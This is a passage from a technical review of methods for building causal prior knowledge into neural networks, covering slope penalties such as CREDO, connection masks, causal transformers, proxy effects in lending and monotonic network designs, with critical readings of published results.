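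The argument holds only if the slopes agree everywhere between the two values. This is a problem for yes-or-no inputs such as asthma, because the data contain only 0 and 1. For example, 3x² − 2x³ has a slope of zero at both points and still rises from 0 to 1 between them. A penalty that checks the slopes only at 0 and 1 would miss this effect, but running the network once with each value and comparing the outputs would detect it.

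### The penalty

For N training records, the penalty is

R = (1/N) Σⱼ max(0, ‖∇f(xⱼ) ⊙ M − δGⱼ‖₁ − ε).

Here ∇f(xⱼ) lists the network's slopes at record j, one for each input. The mask M is a list of ones and zeros that keeps the slopes for which there is a prior and sets the rest to zero. δGⱼ lists the slopes the expert expects, with zeros for the inputs that have no prior. The double bars denote the sum of the absolute differences, and ε is a tolerance. Training minimises the ordinary loss plus λR.

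Suppose that, for one person's record, the network's output has a slope of −0.2 for calories and −0.5 for miles, while the priors are +0.3 and −0.5, all in arbitrary units. The dogs input has no prior, so the mask removes it from the penalty. The calorie slope differs from its prior by 0.5, and the miles slope matches its prior. With a tolerance of 0.1, the penalty for this record is 0.5 + 0 − 0.1 = 0.4. The tolerance is subtracted once from the sum of the gaps, so it does not grow with the number of priors.

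This penalty requires the size of an effect, but the expert may know only its direction. A calorie slope of +0.6 would incur a penalty of 0.2, even if the expert had said only that calories raise BMI. The asthma penalty described earlier applies only when the slope is in the wrong direction. CREDO also compares the slope at every record with the target effect, although that effect is an average. If each mile lowered BMI by 0.8 for half the population and by 0.2 for the other half, the average effect would be −0.5, yet a network that learned these effects would incur a penalty of 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 at every record. Matching every slope is enough to match the average, but the penalty discourages the network from learning real differences between people.

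When an expert provides only the shape of an effect, the programmer must choose a formula and search for its parameters, for example by trying slopes from 0.1 to 2 in steps of 0.1 and keeping the one with the best validation accuracy. The formula can misrepresent the expert's knowledge. For diminishing returns, Kancheti and colleagues suggest bt² − at³ with positive a and b. The slope of that curve, 2bt − 3at², grows until t = b/(3a) and shrinks only after that, so the curve describes increasing returns at low values of t.

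### What it cost in accuracy

Four typical data sets each pair a prediction task with expected causal effects. SANGIOVESE contains 10,000 records simulated from a model of grape growing, and the network predicts whether the yield will be above average. Acidity should lower the yield, while potassium and polyphenols should have no direct effect. COMPAS contains the records of 6,172 criminal defendants, and the network predicts who will reoffend within two years. Race should have no direct effect on the prediction. In AutoMPG, the network predicts the fuel economy of cars, which should fall with engine displacement, horsepower and weight. In Boston Housing, it predicts home values in 506 areas. These values should rise with the number of rooms and fall with crime and nitric oxide pollution.

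The effect error in the table is the root mean square difference between the learned effect curve and the prior, for controlled direct effects. Each pair lists the ordinary network's value first and CREDO's second.

| Data set | Test accuracy | Effect error |
|---|---|---|
| SANGIOVESE | 82.95% → 82.60% | Potassium 0.216 → 0.000; polyphenols 0.273 → 0.000; acidity 0.600 → 0.064 |
| COMPAS | 67.90% → 67.09% | African American 0.055 → 0.016; Asian 0.092 → 0.018; Native American 0.059 → 0.011 |
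| AutoMPG | 88.05% → 87.34% | Displacement 1.144 → 0.212; horsepower 1.036 → 0.081; weight 1.780 → 0.250 |
| Boston Housing | 88.2% → 85.3% | Crime 0.520 → 0.145; nitric oxides 0.165 → 0.080; rooms 0.994 → 0.036 |

Every effect error fell by at least half, and most fell much further. Accuracy fell most on Boston Housing, though only from 90 to 87 correct answers for 102 areas, and training on that dataset took about 12% longer. AutoMPG is the clearest case of CREDO removing an unexpected behaviour. The ordinary network's effect curve for displacement had a correlation of −0.945 with the prior, which means it had learned that larger engines save fuel. With CREDO, the correlation was 0.977.

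CREDO doesn't always help. On simulated data about air pollution and weather, the error in the natural direct effect of latitude rose from 0.309 to 0.400. On a data set of car ratings, the ordinary network had already learned that safer cars are more acceptable, and CREDO reduced accuracy from 99.07% to 97.86%.

Kancheti and colleagues also report Fréchet distances, some of which rise with CREDO. If two people walk from start to end without turning back, one along the learned curve and the other along the prior, the Fréchet distance is the length of the shortest rope that could join them throughout. It rose from 0.566 to 1.524 for displacement and from 0.181 to 1.951 for crime. Taken literally, these figures mean that CREDO improved the typical fit for these inputs but made the worst gap larger.

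That reading is inconsistent with the reported figures. The Fréchet distance must be at least as large as the gap at either end of the curves, and between two nearly straight lines the largest gap is at one of the ends. The Fréchet distance should therefore be at least as large as the root mean square gap, but for displacement in the ordinary network it is half as large, 0.566 against 1.144. The published Fréchet figures look more like the height of the learned curve. If that curve rose by 0.566 while the prior fell by about 1.5, the gap would grow from zero to about 2.1, and its root mean square would be 2.1/√3, or about 1.2, close to the reported 1.144. The larger Fréchet figures would then mean only that the CREDO curves had grown to roughly the right size, so the root mean square errors are probably the safer guide.

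### Zero effects and the COMPAS result

Setting a prior slope to zero tells the network to ignore an input. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, had already trained networks this way, without any causal vocabulary. They treated slopes as explanations, since a steep slope shows that the network relies on an input. An expert marks the inputs that should be irrelevant, record by record if necessary, and training adds

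λ Σₙ Σ_d (Aₙ_d × ∂/∂xₙ_d Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)²,

where Aₙ_d is 1 if input d should not matter for record n and 0 otherwise, and ŷₙₖ is the predicted probability of class k.

Ross and colleagues tested their penalty on images of handwritten digits with a small grey patch in one corner. The shade of the patch revealed the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. The ordinary network got 99.6% of the training images right but only 55% of the test images. Penalising the slope of the network's output with respect to the patch pixels raised test accuracy to about 96%, the level of a network trained on images without patches. The penalty stopped the network from relying on a spurious correlation, but using it required knowing where the patches were.

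Kancheti and colleagues regard their zero-effect penalty as equivalent to this one, so they did not compare the two. CREDO also lets users specify slopes other than zero, and it distinguishes direct from total effects. The COMPAS result is therefore evidence for slope penalties in general more than for CREDO in particular.

It also shows that a zero direct effect may change little. Fairness was measured as each group's rate of favourable predictions divided by the privileged group's rate, so 1 means equal treatment. For African Americans the ratio rose only from 0.82 to 0.83. It improved from 0.63 to 0.82 for Native Americans and worsened from 0.95 to 0.84 for Asians, but both groups are small in these records, so a few predictions could have caused either change.

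In Kancheti and colleagues' formula, the ratio compares interventions on race alone, so a network in which race has almost no direct effect should score close to 1. The score of 0.83 suggests that they compared the groups as they are, including other differences such as past convictions. CREDO still lets those differences affect the network's predictions. Whether they should is a question about fairness that the method can't answer. Kancheti and colleagues mention college admissions, where one might let a demographic feature affect the decision only through a test score.

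### Noisy inputs

The CREDO paper predicts that correct causal effects will make a network more robust, and tests this by adding random noise to the inputs of the test records. On SANGIOVESE, the CREDO network was more accurate than the ordinary network at all three noise levels, by between 0.55 and 1.6 percentage points. On AutoMPG, it was less accurate at the lowest noise variance, 0.2 (84.80% against 86.07%), but more accurate at 0.5 (83.54% against 79.74%) and much more accurate at 1.0 (79.74% against 68.35%).

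All six AutoMPG percentages correspond to whole numbers of cars out of 79. At low noise, CREDO got 67 right and the ordinary network got 68, so CREDO's apparent failure is a difference of one car. At the highest noise, CREDO got 63 right and the ordinary network got 54, and this nine-car difference is harder to dismiss.

It is less clear that the improvement comes from causal knowledge. A network with gentler slopes amplifies noise less, whatever made them gentler, and Ross and colleagues point out that shrinking all slopes can improve generalisation by itself. If the Fréchet figures do measure the height of the curves, the ordinary network's response to weight was nearly twice as large as CREDO's. Comparing CREDO with a penalty that shrinks every slope equally would help to separate the two explanations.

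### Effects in the network and effects in the world

The proof that a direct effect is identifiable concerns the prediction, Ŷ, so it holds even for a network that has learned false relationships. In the pneumonia case, one could have calculated how much asthma lowered the predicted risk without learning how asthma affects real patients. CREDO uses knowledge of the world only through the prior. Kancheti and colleagues assume that the prior is correct, and in their tests an incorrect prior lowered accuracy.

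The effect errors in the table above mean different things for simulated and real data. On simulated data, the priors come from the equations that generated the records, so a smaller error means that the network is closer to the truth. On real data, the true curve is unknown, so Kancheti and colleagues measured the distance to the prior they had imposed, whose parameters they had chosen by validation accuracy. A smaller error there shows only that the penalty brought the network closer to that prior.

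Their measure of effects is also narrow. Averaging over all other inputs takes a lot of computation, so they used an approximation that sets the other inputs to their means and corrects for their spread using the network's curvature. But their networks used ReLU units, which produce a function made of flat pieces, with zero curvature almost everywhere. If they measured effects on the network's raw scores, as the large errors suggest, the correction is zero, and the reported effect is the response for one imaginary record with average values throughout. For COMPAS, this record would be a defendant who belongs partly to every racial group.

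Tuning the prior on validation accuracy causes a deeper problem, because the most accurate slope may differ from the causal one. In a simulation with a true slope of 2, Kancheti and colleagues tried slopes between 1 and 3, and the true one gave the highest accuracy, 87.6%, against 87.0% for the ordinary network. But the network received every confounder in that simulation as an input, so the most accurate slope was also the causal one. In the pneumonia records, the most accurate slope for asthma is negative, while the causal slope is positive. A search restricted to positive slopes would therefore tend to choose the smallest one on the list, leaving the expert's knowledge with almost no effect on the prediction.

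When the validation data share the misleading pattern, Ross and colleagues advise against tuning λ on validation accuracy. They recommend increasing λ until the penalty and the ordinary loss are about equal in size. This helps set the penalty's strength, but the size of the slope must still come from outside the data.

### Beyond the training records

Like other penalties, CREDO is applied only at the training records. If those records all describe runners, nothing corrects the calorie slope for someone who eats a lot and never runs, which is the case of concern in the BMI example. Kancheti and colleagues assume that every value of T can occur with every combination of the other inputs, but the BMI example violates that assumption.

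One of the CREDO paper's own tests suggests that the method gives weak protection outside the training range. Networks were trained on sin x + eʸ with both inputs between 0 and 1, then tested with y between 1 and 2. CREDO reduced the mean squared error from 21.75 to 20.29, which still means a typical error of about 4.5 when the correct answers lie between 2.7 and 8.2.

Claes, Geurts and Huynh-Thu (2026), in *Steering Neural Network Training through Interpretable Constraints Based on Partial Dependence*, found a partial remedy. They constrain the network's average response, known as partial dependence:

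PD(t) = (1/N) Σᵢ f(t, other inputs of record i).

To calculate the average curve's value at an age of 50, for instance, one sets the age in every record to 50, runs the network on all the records and averages the outputs. Apart from a constant, this is the averaged controlled direct effect that CREDO defines. Unlike CREDO's penalty, this one compares only the average curve with the expert's curve, so the curves for individual records can differ from the expert's. In the running example with slopes of −0.8 and −0.2, this penalty would be zero.

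The expert supplies only the form of the curve, such as a × ln(age) + b. Training alternates between adjusting the network to fit the curve and adjusting a and b to fit the network. Because the penalty requires no outcomes, Claes and colleagues could choose the input values at which to apply it. They compared applying it at the values found in the training data with applying it at evenly spaced values across the whole range of interest.

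In one test, networks predicted the strength of concrete, which grows roughly with the logarithm of its age. They were trained on at most 100 samples, none older than 15 days, and tested on 706 older ones. Applying the penalty at the training ages gave little or no benefit, and it made the predictions worse with the smaller training sets. Applying it at evenly spaced ages brought the error close to that of networks trained on concrete of all ages. In a second test, networks predicted the acidity of lakes and rivers from their alkalinity and other features. The training data only included alkalinities below 250, on a scale that typically runs to 8,000. Applying the penalty at the training values produced the worst networks, and applying it at evenly spaced values produced by far the best.

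However, an average can hide opposite effects on different individuals. If a treatment helps half the patients and harms the other half equally, its partial dependence is flat. A network could satisfy a rule about the average effect of asthma while lowering the predicted risk for some asthmatics. Claes and colleagues acknowledge that effects can cancel and suggest constraining individual curves as a next step. The calculation is also slow, because each grid value requires a run over the whole sample. The other inputs still come from the training records, so if the data include only runners, a grid of calorie values would describe only runners who eat more or less. Including people who never run would require varying miles as well, and the penalty would still cover only a finite set of points.

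### Effects among the inputs

*Enhancing the Performance of Neural Networks Through Causal Discovery and Integration of Domain Knowledge* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) extends CREDO's penalty to relationships between the inputs themselves. It describes known causal relationships as "guardrails to prevent unexpected behaviours". An algorithm first proposes a causal graph from the data, and experts delete or add arrows. The network then takes only the variables with no causes in the graph as inputs and predicts all the others. Because it predicts the intermediate variables, a penalty can apply to the slope between any cause and its effect. In a test on wine, one constraint linked alcohol content to another chemical measurement instead of to the quality score.

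Zhang and colleagues added expert knowledge in steps on the Boston Housing dataset. The mean squared error was 0.187 without expert knowledge, 0.0906 after experts edited the graph, and 0.0822 after they also added five slope constraints. The slope constraints therefore reduced the remaining error by about 9% and accounted for a small share of the total improvement. Changing the weight of the slope penalty also made little difference, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the penalty being small compared with the other losses.

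Some of the larger gain may come only from the edited network having more information about each area than the original. When the experts removed three arrows, two variables, including the share of lower-status residents, changed from prediction targets to inputs. The arrow they added from crime to home values made crime an input as well.

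## Cutting non-causal connections out of a network

A penalty like CREDO's can push an unwanted slope towards zero, but only at the training records. If an expert knows that owning a dog has no direct effect on BMI, a programmer can delete every connection that carries the number of dogs to the BMI prediction. The slope is then exactly zero for everyone, including people unlike anyone in the training data.

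The tool for this is a mask, a matrix of zeros and ones with one entry for each weight in a layer. A masked layer computes

output = σ(input × (W ⊙ M) + b),

where W holds the weights, M is the mask, ⊙ multiplies matching entries, b holds constants, and σ is a fixed curve that acts on each unit separately. A zero in M removes its weight, and training cannot bring it back.

### From arrows to masks

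Suppose the causal graph is dogs → miles → BMI, and a single network receives all three variables and predicts each from its causes. The network has one hidden layer with one unit per variable. Each group of digits in the table shows where connections from that row may go, in the order dogs, miles, BMI.

| From | First mask | Second mask: diagonal only | Product | Second mask: diagonal and arrows | Product |
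|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 0 1 0 | 1 0 0 | 0 1 0 | 1 1 0 | 0 1 1 |
| Miles | 0 0 1 | 0 1 0 | 0 0 1 | 0 1 1 | 0 0 1 |
| BMI | 0 0 0 | 0 0 1 | 0 0 0 | 0 0 1 | 0 0 0 |

The first mask is the causal graph, with a 1 for each arrow. Multiplying the two masks gives the number of routes from each input to each output. If an entry is zero, there is no route, so that input cannot affect that output whatever the weights are. A non-zero entry allows an effect but doesn't guarantee one, since the weights along the route may still be zero. When the second mask has ones only on its diagonal, the entry from dogs to BMI is 0.

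The first mask must have zeros on its diagonal, or the network could copy a person's BMI into its own prediction. The second mask needs ones on its diagonal, because if a programmer used the graph without them for both layers, the product of the masks would contain a single 1, from dogs to BMI, and that connection should be missing.

Vowels, Rochat and Akbari (2024), in *CaTs and DAGs*, call networks of this kind causal fully connected networks. Their masks include both the diagonal and the arrows in every layer after the first. These masks exclude effects and unrelated variables but let indirect causes through, although they write that only direct causes can contribute to a prediction. The last column of the table has a 1 from dogs to BMI because the number of dogs reaches the hidden unit for miles, and from there the BMI output. Multiplying the masks shows whether a network excludes indirect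 causes as well.

### Learning the graph along with the task

Masks require a graph, and few experts can draw a complete one. Kyono, Zhang and van der Schaar (2020), in *CASTLE*, let a network learn a graph while it learns its main task. For d inputs and one outcome, CASTLE trains d + 1 sub-networks, each of which predicts one variable from all the others. The sub-networks have separate input layers but share their hidden layers. Training minimises

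prediction error + λ × (reconstruction error + loop penalty + β × total size of the input weights).

The reconstruction error measures how well the sub-networks predict all the variables, and the last term pushes weak connections towards zero. The loop penalty is there because a causal graph cannot contain loops. It equals

(trace(e^S) − (d + 1))²,

where entry (k, j) of S is the sum of the squared input weights from variable k to the sub-network for variable j. The diagonal of S² is non-zero if two variables feed each other, the diagonal of S³ reveals loops of three, and so on. The exponential combines all these powers and the trace adds up the diagonal, so the trace equals d + 1 only when there are no loops. If two variables predict each other with strength 1, the trace is about 3.086 and the penalty about 1.18. Removing either direction brings the trace down to 2 and the penalty to zero.

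Variables that share causes with the outcome also help, because the shared layers learn useful patterns by predicting them. Kyono and colleagues report that CASTLE predicted new data better than other popular methods for preventing overfitting, on simulated and real data sets.

Those new data came from the same distribution as the training data, and CASTLE is meant only for such data. The CASTLE paper acknowledges that if some variable predicts the outcome much better than its causes do, the network will use that variable and the learned graph may be wrong. In the Alzheimer's example, CASTLE might well rely on tau protein, which is an effect of the disease, rather than on the gene that helps cause it.

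### Letting experts contest the graph

Russo and Toni (2022), in *Causal Discovery and Knowledge Injection for Contestable Neural Networks*, have an expert correct such mistakes. Their program trains a CASTLE network and measures the strength of each connection by the size of its input weights. It draws an arrow from one variable to another if the connection in that direction is stronger than the reverse and exceeds a threshold. This rule removes two-way links but could leave a loop of three variables. The expert can then change the threshold or delete arrows. An injection algorithm sets the input weights to zero wherever the graph has no arrow and trains the rest. The process repeats until the expert has no more objections. An expert can also supply part of the graph at the start and allow connections in both directions between the other pairs of variables.

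Russo and Toni compared injected networks with plain CASTLE on four data sets. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 in Adult, whether a borrower will repay in HELOC, and house prices in the other two, which cover California and Boston. In the main test, the program tried 10 to 15 thresholds for each data set and kept the graph that gave the best predictions, without input from an expert. The table shows some of the results. Lower squared error and higher AUC are better.

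| Data set | Training examples | Connections kept | CASTLE | Injected graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California (squared error) | 100 | 31 of 72 | 7.05 | 2.94 |
| California (squared error) | 20,000 | 31 of 72 | 0.66 | 1.02 |
| Boston (squared error) | 500 | 48 of 182 | 21.95 | 20.45 |
| Adult (AUC) | 20,000 | 46 of 210 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| HELOC (AUC) | 10,000 | 85 of 552 | 0.80 | 0.79 |

Russo and Toni's headline claim that injection improves performance "up to 2.4x" comes from the California dataset with 100 examples, where CASTLE's error was 7.05 and the injected network's was 2.94. CASTLE's error had a standard deviation of 12.81, so a few runs with very large errors probably account for much of the gap. CASTLE's error also rose from 2.33 with 500 examples to 4.91 with 5,000, which suggests unstable training. With 20,000 examples, injection increased the error by more than half, although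 Russo and Toni write that performance fell by at most 1%. Their other headline figure, a reduction of "up to 85%", is the share of input-layer weights that injection removed on HELOC, where AUC fell by no more than 0.01.

Most of the gain on Adult seems to come from pruning rather than expert knowledge. Russo and Toni wrote some common-sense rules, such as that nothing in the data can cause a person's age, sex or race. A network with only these rules kept 116 connections and reached an AUC of 0.77, about the same as CASTLE. They then took the automatically chosen graph, in which income caused sex and age, and deleted the arrows that broke their rules. This left 30 connections, a seventh of the original number, and AUC stayed at 0.86. This is a weak test of the correction because none of the deleted arrows pointed to income, so the income prediction kept the same inputs.

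Russo and Toni also tested injection on simulated data, where they knew the true graph and gave the network 20% of its arrows. With at most 100 records per variable, the network recovered more of the graph than those arrows alone would explain. Prediction error fell by up to 15% in small samples, but the difference was not statistically significant. They have not yet tried the loop with outside experts. It also lets an expert forbid a connection but not require one.

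### Masked attention and shifted data

Transformers, the networks behind large language models, need a different kind of mask. A transformer for tabular data can give each variable its own slot. At every layer, a score for each pair of slots determines how much one reads from the other, and the softmax function turns the scores s into weights eˢ / Σeˢ. Vowels and colleagues propose the Causal Transformer (CaT), in which each variable's slot can read only from the slots of its direct causes. The slot starts out the same for every record, so it never contains the value it has to predict.

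To block attention to forbidden variables, the paper's formula multiplies their scores by zero before the softmax. A score of zero still produces a positive weight, because e⁰ = 1. With one permitted variable scoring 2 and one forbidden variable, the forbidden one would receive 12% of the attention. The paper's proof assumes that forbidden weights are exactly zero, which a program can achieve by setting the forbidden scores to minus infinity.

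Vowels and colleagues tested both designs on a simulation in which a treatment D affects an outcome Y, partly through L₁, and Y in turn affects L₂:

L₁ = 0.8D + noise

Y = 0.8D + 0.4L₁ + noise

L₂ = 0.7Y + 0.6D + noise

Each noise term has a variance of 1. The correct mask keeps L₂ out of the prediction of Y, which makes the prediction less accurate because L₂ contains information about Y. Under these equations, the lowest possible mean squared error is 1.00 without L₂ and 0.67 with it.

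Suppose that an instrument starts reading L₂ two units too high. The best unmasked predictor gives L₂ a weight of 0.47, so its predictions of Y all rise by 0.94 and its error increases to 1.55. The masked predictor's error stays at 1.00. The unmasked predictor would still be more accurate if the instrument error were below about 1.2 units, so a mask is worth using only if the expected shift is large enough.

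The published results follow this pattern. With the correct graph, the squared error was 1.00 for CaT and 1.02 for the causal fully connected network, compared with 0.56 for an ordinary network. According to the paper's main text, the correct graph gave the lowest prediction error, but the paper's table and supplement show that it gave the highest. The error in the estimated effect of D was 0.06 for CaT and 0.15 for the causal fully connected network, but about 2.3 for the models without a graph. When Vowels and colleagues shifted the inputs, the predictions of ordinary models changed a lot, while those of the masked networks remained stable. The exact figures may be unreliable, because a squared error of 0.56 is impossible under the printed equations. The simulation probably used other coefficients.

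They also prove that CaT's prediction of Y from its direct causes does not change when the shift affects only variables that are not direct or indirect causes of Y. The proof assumes that the graph is right, the mechanisms stay the same and the network has learned them.

Test error is a poor guide to whether a network has captured the mechanism. Rahman (2026) proves something similar for simple logistic models in *Estimation-Prediction Tradeoff in Causal Probabilistic Temporal Graphs*. The model's parameter can be estimated most precisely when the two possible outcomes are almost equally likely, which is also when the outcome is hardest to predict.

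Standard benchmarks for estimating causal effects do not show whether masks help. On one about twin births, CaT's error in the average effect was 0.013, compared with 0.007 for an ordinary transformer without a graph. On another, CaT's error was 4.26, compared with 1.79 for a random forest (an average of many decision trees). Vowels and colleagues point out that these benchmarks all assume the same simple graph, so knowing the graph gives a model no advantage.

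### Graphs with gaps

Experts are often sure of some arrows in a causal graph and unsure of others. Vowels and colleagues advise leaving a doubtful arrow in, since removing it is the stronger assumption. In *Use What You Know*, Reuter, Dhir and colleagues (2026) instead let the user mark it as unknown. They study causal foundation models, which are transformers trained on many simulated data sets with known causes so that they can estimate effects in a new data set without retraining.

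For each pair of variables, the user enters 1 if one is known to cause the other, −1 if it is known not to, and 0 if nobody knows. Indirect causes count, since people can be confident that smoking causes cancer without knowing all the biological steps. Many of the −1 entries come from dates, because later events cannot cause earlier ones.

Reuter and colleagues compared a hard mask, which blocks attention to known non-causes, with learned adjustments that raise the attention scores of known causes and lower those of known non-causes. The adjustments worked better, possibly because the model has to infer the mechanisms from the data, and variables that do not cause the outcome can still help with that. But the adjustments do not guarantee that the model ignores known non-causes, since lowering a score by 3 only reduces its attention weight, before rescaling, to about 5% of its former size.

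On three of four partly simulated benchmarks, giving the model an incomplete graph reduced its error in the average effect, in one case from 0.46 to 0.17 of the true effect. On the fourth, where the treated and untreated groups were very unequal in size, the error rose from 0.98 to 1.09, though the graph helped after the researchers rebalanced the groups. The gains on fully simulated data were small. Reversing arrows harmed performance quickly, while marking the same arrows as unknown harmed it gradually, so an expert who is unsure does better to leave the entry at 0. All the tests assumed no hidden variables.

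### When better graphs did not explain better predictions

In *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*, Ghosh, Paleja and Campbell (2026) asked whether a more accurate graph leads to better predictions. They trained world models, networks that predict an environment's next state from its current state and the agents' actions. In their simulations, agents had to open doors in the right order, avoid collisions or pass each other in a narrow corridor.

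Expert agents coordinate, so a model trained only on their behaviour may learn that coordination as if it were part of the physics. The researchers therefore had each agent replace its expert action with a random one with probability σ. An algorithm then estimated a causal graph from the recorded behaviour, and the network used the graph to weight its inputs.

Across 1,240 trained models, those with more accurate graphs also predicted better when agents behaved in unfamiliar ways. But this association vanished among models with the same σ, because more randomness in the actions had improved both the graphs and the predictions. When the models could observe the whole environment, a model without a graph did as well as the masked model on the same data.

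A correlation between graph accuracy and performance is not evidence that the graph helped. Where agents can safely try random actions, collecting data from those actions may help more than drawing a graph.

The mask in these experiments was weak, which is one reason the result does not show that causal graphs are useless. The mask multiplied each input by a single number, which in the simplest setting is α/(α + p), where p is the p-value of the input's most significant link and α is the significance threshold. With α = 0.05 and p = 0.5, the input still passes through at 9% of its strength, and the next layer can undo this reduction with larger weights. A single number per input also cannot block an input from one output while allowing it for another.

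In a separate test on tic-tac-toe, Ghosh and colleagues gave each square of the board its own network, which received only the inputs its mask allowed. Masks with the same number of connections in random places did worse in every run than the mask based on the true causal graph, and with a million training games their error was 10,000 to 100,000 times larger. When a player moved twice in a row, which the normal rules forbid, the model with the true mask predicted the board as well as it did after legal moves, while the unmasked model often failed.

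In the main simulations, the mask helped when agents could see only part of the environment and when the layout changed. Using a corrupted mask was worse than using no mask.

Not everyone can collect random actions, either. Ghosh and colleagues advise against uniform random actions outside simulation without a separate safety layer, and random actions would be unethical in the pneumonia case. We cannot tell from their experiments how much an expert's graph is worth when random actions cannot be collected.

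### Race through postcode

Even a perfect mask has a serious limitation, because a banned variable can still affect the prediction through a permitted one. Russo and Toni note that their masks remove direct effects but not indirect ones. In the pneumonia records, for example, wheezing could act as a proxy for asthma. A more familiar example is a lender that removes race from its model but keeps postcode, which can act as a proxy for race.

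In an invented example, half of a city's loan applicants belong to group A and half to group B. In the past, 30% of group A and 10% of group B failed to repay. Group A makes up 80% of applicants in the north and 20% in the south. Within each group, location makes no difference to repayment, so a network that receives both an applicant's group and location would learn to ignore location.

If we mask the group and retrain, the network predicts a risk of 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 10% = 26% in the north and 14% in the south. The average prediction is 23.6% for group A and 16.4% for group B, so 7.2 points of the original 20-point gap remain. In a more segregated city, with 95% of northern applicants and 5% of southern ones in group A, 16.2 points would remain. Masking makes group membership a hidden confounder, so the network now relies on postcode, which would otherwise not have affected its predictions.

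The lender could mask the postcode too, but would lose any legitimate information in it, and other inputs might act as proxies for the group instead. To check the mask, the lender could train a second model to predict the banned variable from the permitted inputs. If that model succeeds, the mask offers little protection. Alternatively, the lender could include the group as an input during training, so that the network doesn't attribute the group's risk to location, and then average the predictions over both groups when assessing an applicant. In the example, everyone would get a predicted risk of 20%.

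### Permitted inputs, wrong direction

If a hard mask leaves no path from an input to an output, that input cannot affect that output, whatever the weights or the values of the other inputs. The mask does not limit how the network uses the inputs still connected to that output.

A mask does not solve the pneumonia problem. Asthma does affect the risk of death, so a correct mask keeps its connection, and the network can still learn the rule that asthma lowers the risk. Cutting the connection would be little better, because the network would then ignore a danger that doctors know about. Doctors know the direction of the effect, which a mask of zeros and ones cannot express.

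## Fixing the direction of an effect for every input

A mask cannot tell a network that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but a condition on the direction of the effect can. A network f is monotonic in an input z if

f(x, z + δ) ≥ f(x, z) for every x, every z and every δ > 0,

where x stands for all the other inputs, which stay the same on both sides. If the output should never rise, the inequality is reversed. The asthma rule is the case in which z can only be 0 or 1.

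*Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints* (Wang and Gupta, 2020) gives an example of what can happen without such a condition. Wang and Gupta used records of 30,000 Taiwanese credit card users to predict who would default, at first from only two inputs, marital status and how many months overdue the April bill was. Their unconstrained model gave people five or six months behind a lower risk than people two or three months behind. A lender using it as a credit score would have given some borrowers worse scores for catching up on their payments. Only 122 training examples were three or more months overdue, and the model had fitted the noise in them. When Wang and Gupta made the risk monotonic in the number of months overdue, the reversal disappeared, and test accuracy went from 81.55% to 81.60%.

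A penalty on slopes with the wrong sign applies only at the inputs sampled during training. To fix the direction of an effect for every input, one can either design the network so that the direction is always correct, or train an ordinary network and then verify that the direction is correct for every input.

### Non-negative weights and rising activations

Each layer of a standard network computes σ(Wh + b), where h is the output of the previous layer. Suppose that no weight in W is negative and that the activation σ never falls as its input rises. If one of the network's inputs goes up, no entry of Wh + b in the first layer can go down, because each entry adds up the inputs multiplied by non-negative weights. None of the first layer's outputs can then go down, and the same argument applies to each later layer. *Conformal Quantile Regression for Neural Probabilistic Constitutive Modeling*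 (2026) presents this as a short induction. It also shows that such a network can be trained with ordinary methods by storing an unrestricted number for each weight and using its square.

If an input should lower the output, a programmer can reverse its sign before it enters the network. Inputs whose effects have no known direction can first go through an ordinary network, which feeds its outputs into the monotonic layers. The proof doesn't depend on any data, so the guarantee also covers patients unlike anyone in the training records.

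Non-negative weights limit what a network can represent when it uses ReLU, the most popular activation. ReLU computes max(0, x), whose slope is 0 below zero and 1 above. Because the slope never decreases as x rises, the function is convex. *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto, 2025) explains that adding convex functions with non-negative weights gives another convex function, and so does feeding one rising convex function into another. A ReLU network with non-negative weights can therefore represent an effect that accelerates but not one that levels off. In the credit example, the network's raw score would have to rise at least as much between the fifth and sixth months as between the first and second, even if the first missed payment were the most informative.

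Sigmoid activations, which flatten out at both ends, avoid this problem. But they pass on almost no gradient in their flat regions, which slows training. They also keep the output within fixed bounds, so the network cannot continue a trend beyond its training data.

### Alternating ReLU with its reflection

The cure is to alternate ReLU with its reflection, −max(0, −x), which equals min(0, x). The reflection has a slope of 1 below zero and 0 above, so it rises and then levels off. Using ReLU in one layer and the reflection in the next can produce

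min(0, max(0, x + 0.5) − 1).

At x = −1, the inner part is max(0, −0.5) = 0, and min(0, 0 − 1) = −1. At x = 0, the inner part is 0.5, and the result is min(0, −0.5) = −0.5. At x = 1, the inner part is 1.5, and min(0, 0.5) = 0. The function stays at −1 until x = −0.5, climbs to 0 at x = 0.5 and remains there, which no convex function can do. Replacing x with 100x makes the climb a hundred times steeper, so it is nearly a jump. (Applying the reflection first can give the same ramp one unit higher. Sartor and colleagues print the two versions as equal, but the constant in the next layer can absorb the difference.)

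Their main theorem concerns networks with four layers, three of them hidden, with non-negative weights and activations that flatten out on alternating sides. Such a network can fit any finite set of points taken from a monotonic function, so these networks can approximate any monotonic function.

The proof sorts the points by target value and constructs a network whose output rises in steps. Units in the first layer divide the input space with flat boundaries. The second layer combines these divisions into regions, each containing a particular point and no point with a higher place in the order. The third layer combines the regions into sets, one for each level, containing all the points at or above that level. The last layer adds up the steps. If three points have targets of 2, 5 and 9, the output starts at 2, gains 3 at the second level and gains another 4 at the third. Because the points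 are sorted, no step is negative, so the last layer's weights can be non-negative too.

Earlier researchers had proved that four layers suffice with threshold units, which jump from 0 to 1. Gradient descent cannot train these units because their slope is zero everywhere except at the jump. The new theorem covers ReLU, but it guarantees only that good weights exist. Sartor and colleagues warn that such networks are sensitive to their starting values and can begin training with no gradient.

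Their practical design lets the weights take any sign. It splits them into a positive part W⁺ and a negative part W⁻, and each layer computes

W⁺σ(h) + W⁻σ(−h) + b.

With ReLU, a weight of 2 contributes 2 max(0, h), and a weight of −2 contributes −2 max(0, −h), which equals 2 min(0, h). Both rise with h, so the sign of a weight only determines whether ReLU or its reflection is used, and that sign can be learned in training.

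### How the designs compare

Sartor and colleagues tested their design on five data sets: COMPAS, AutoMPG, Loan Defaulter, Heart Disease and Blog Feedback. The task in Blog Feedback is to predict how many comments a blog post will receive in the next day. The table compares their design with some earlier ones. Min-max networks take maximums and minimums of linear functions, and deep lattice networks interpolate between learned values on a grid.

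| Design | COMPAS (accuracy) | Loan Defaulter (accuracy) | Heart Disease (accuracy) | AutoMPG (mean squared error) | Blog Feedback (root mean squared error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
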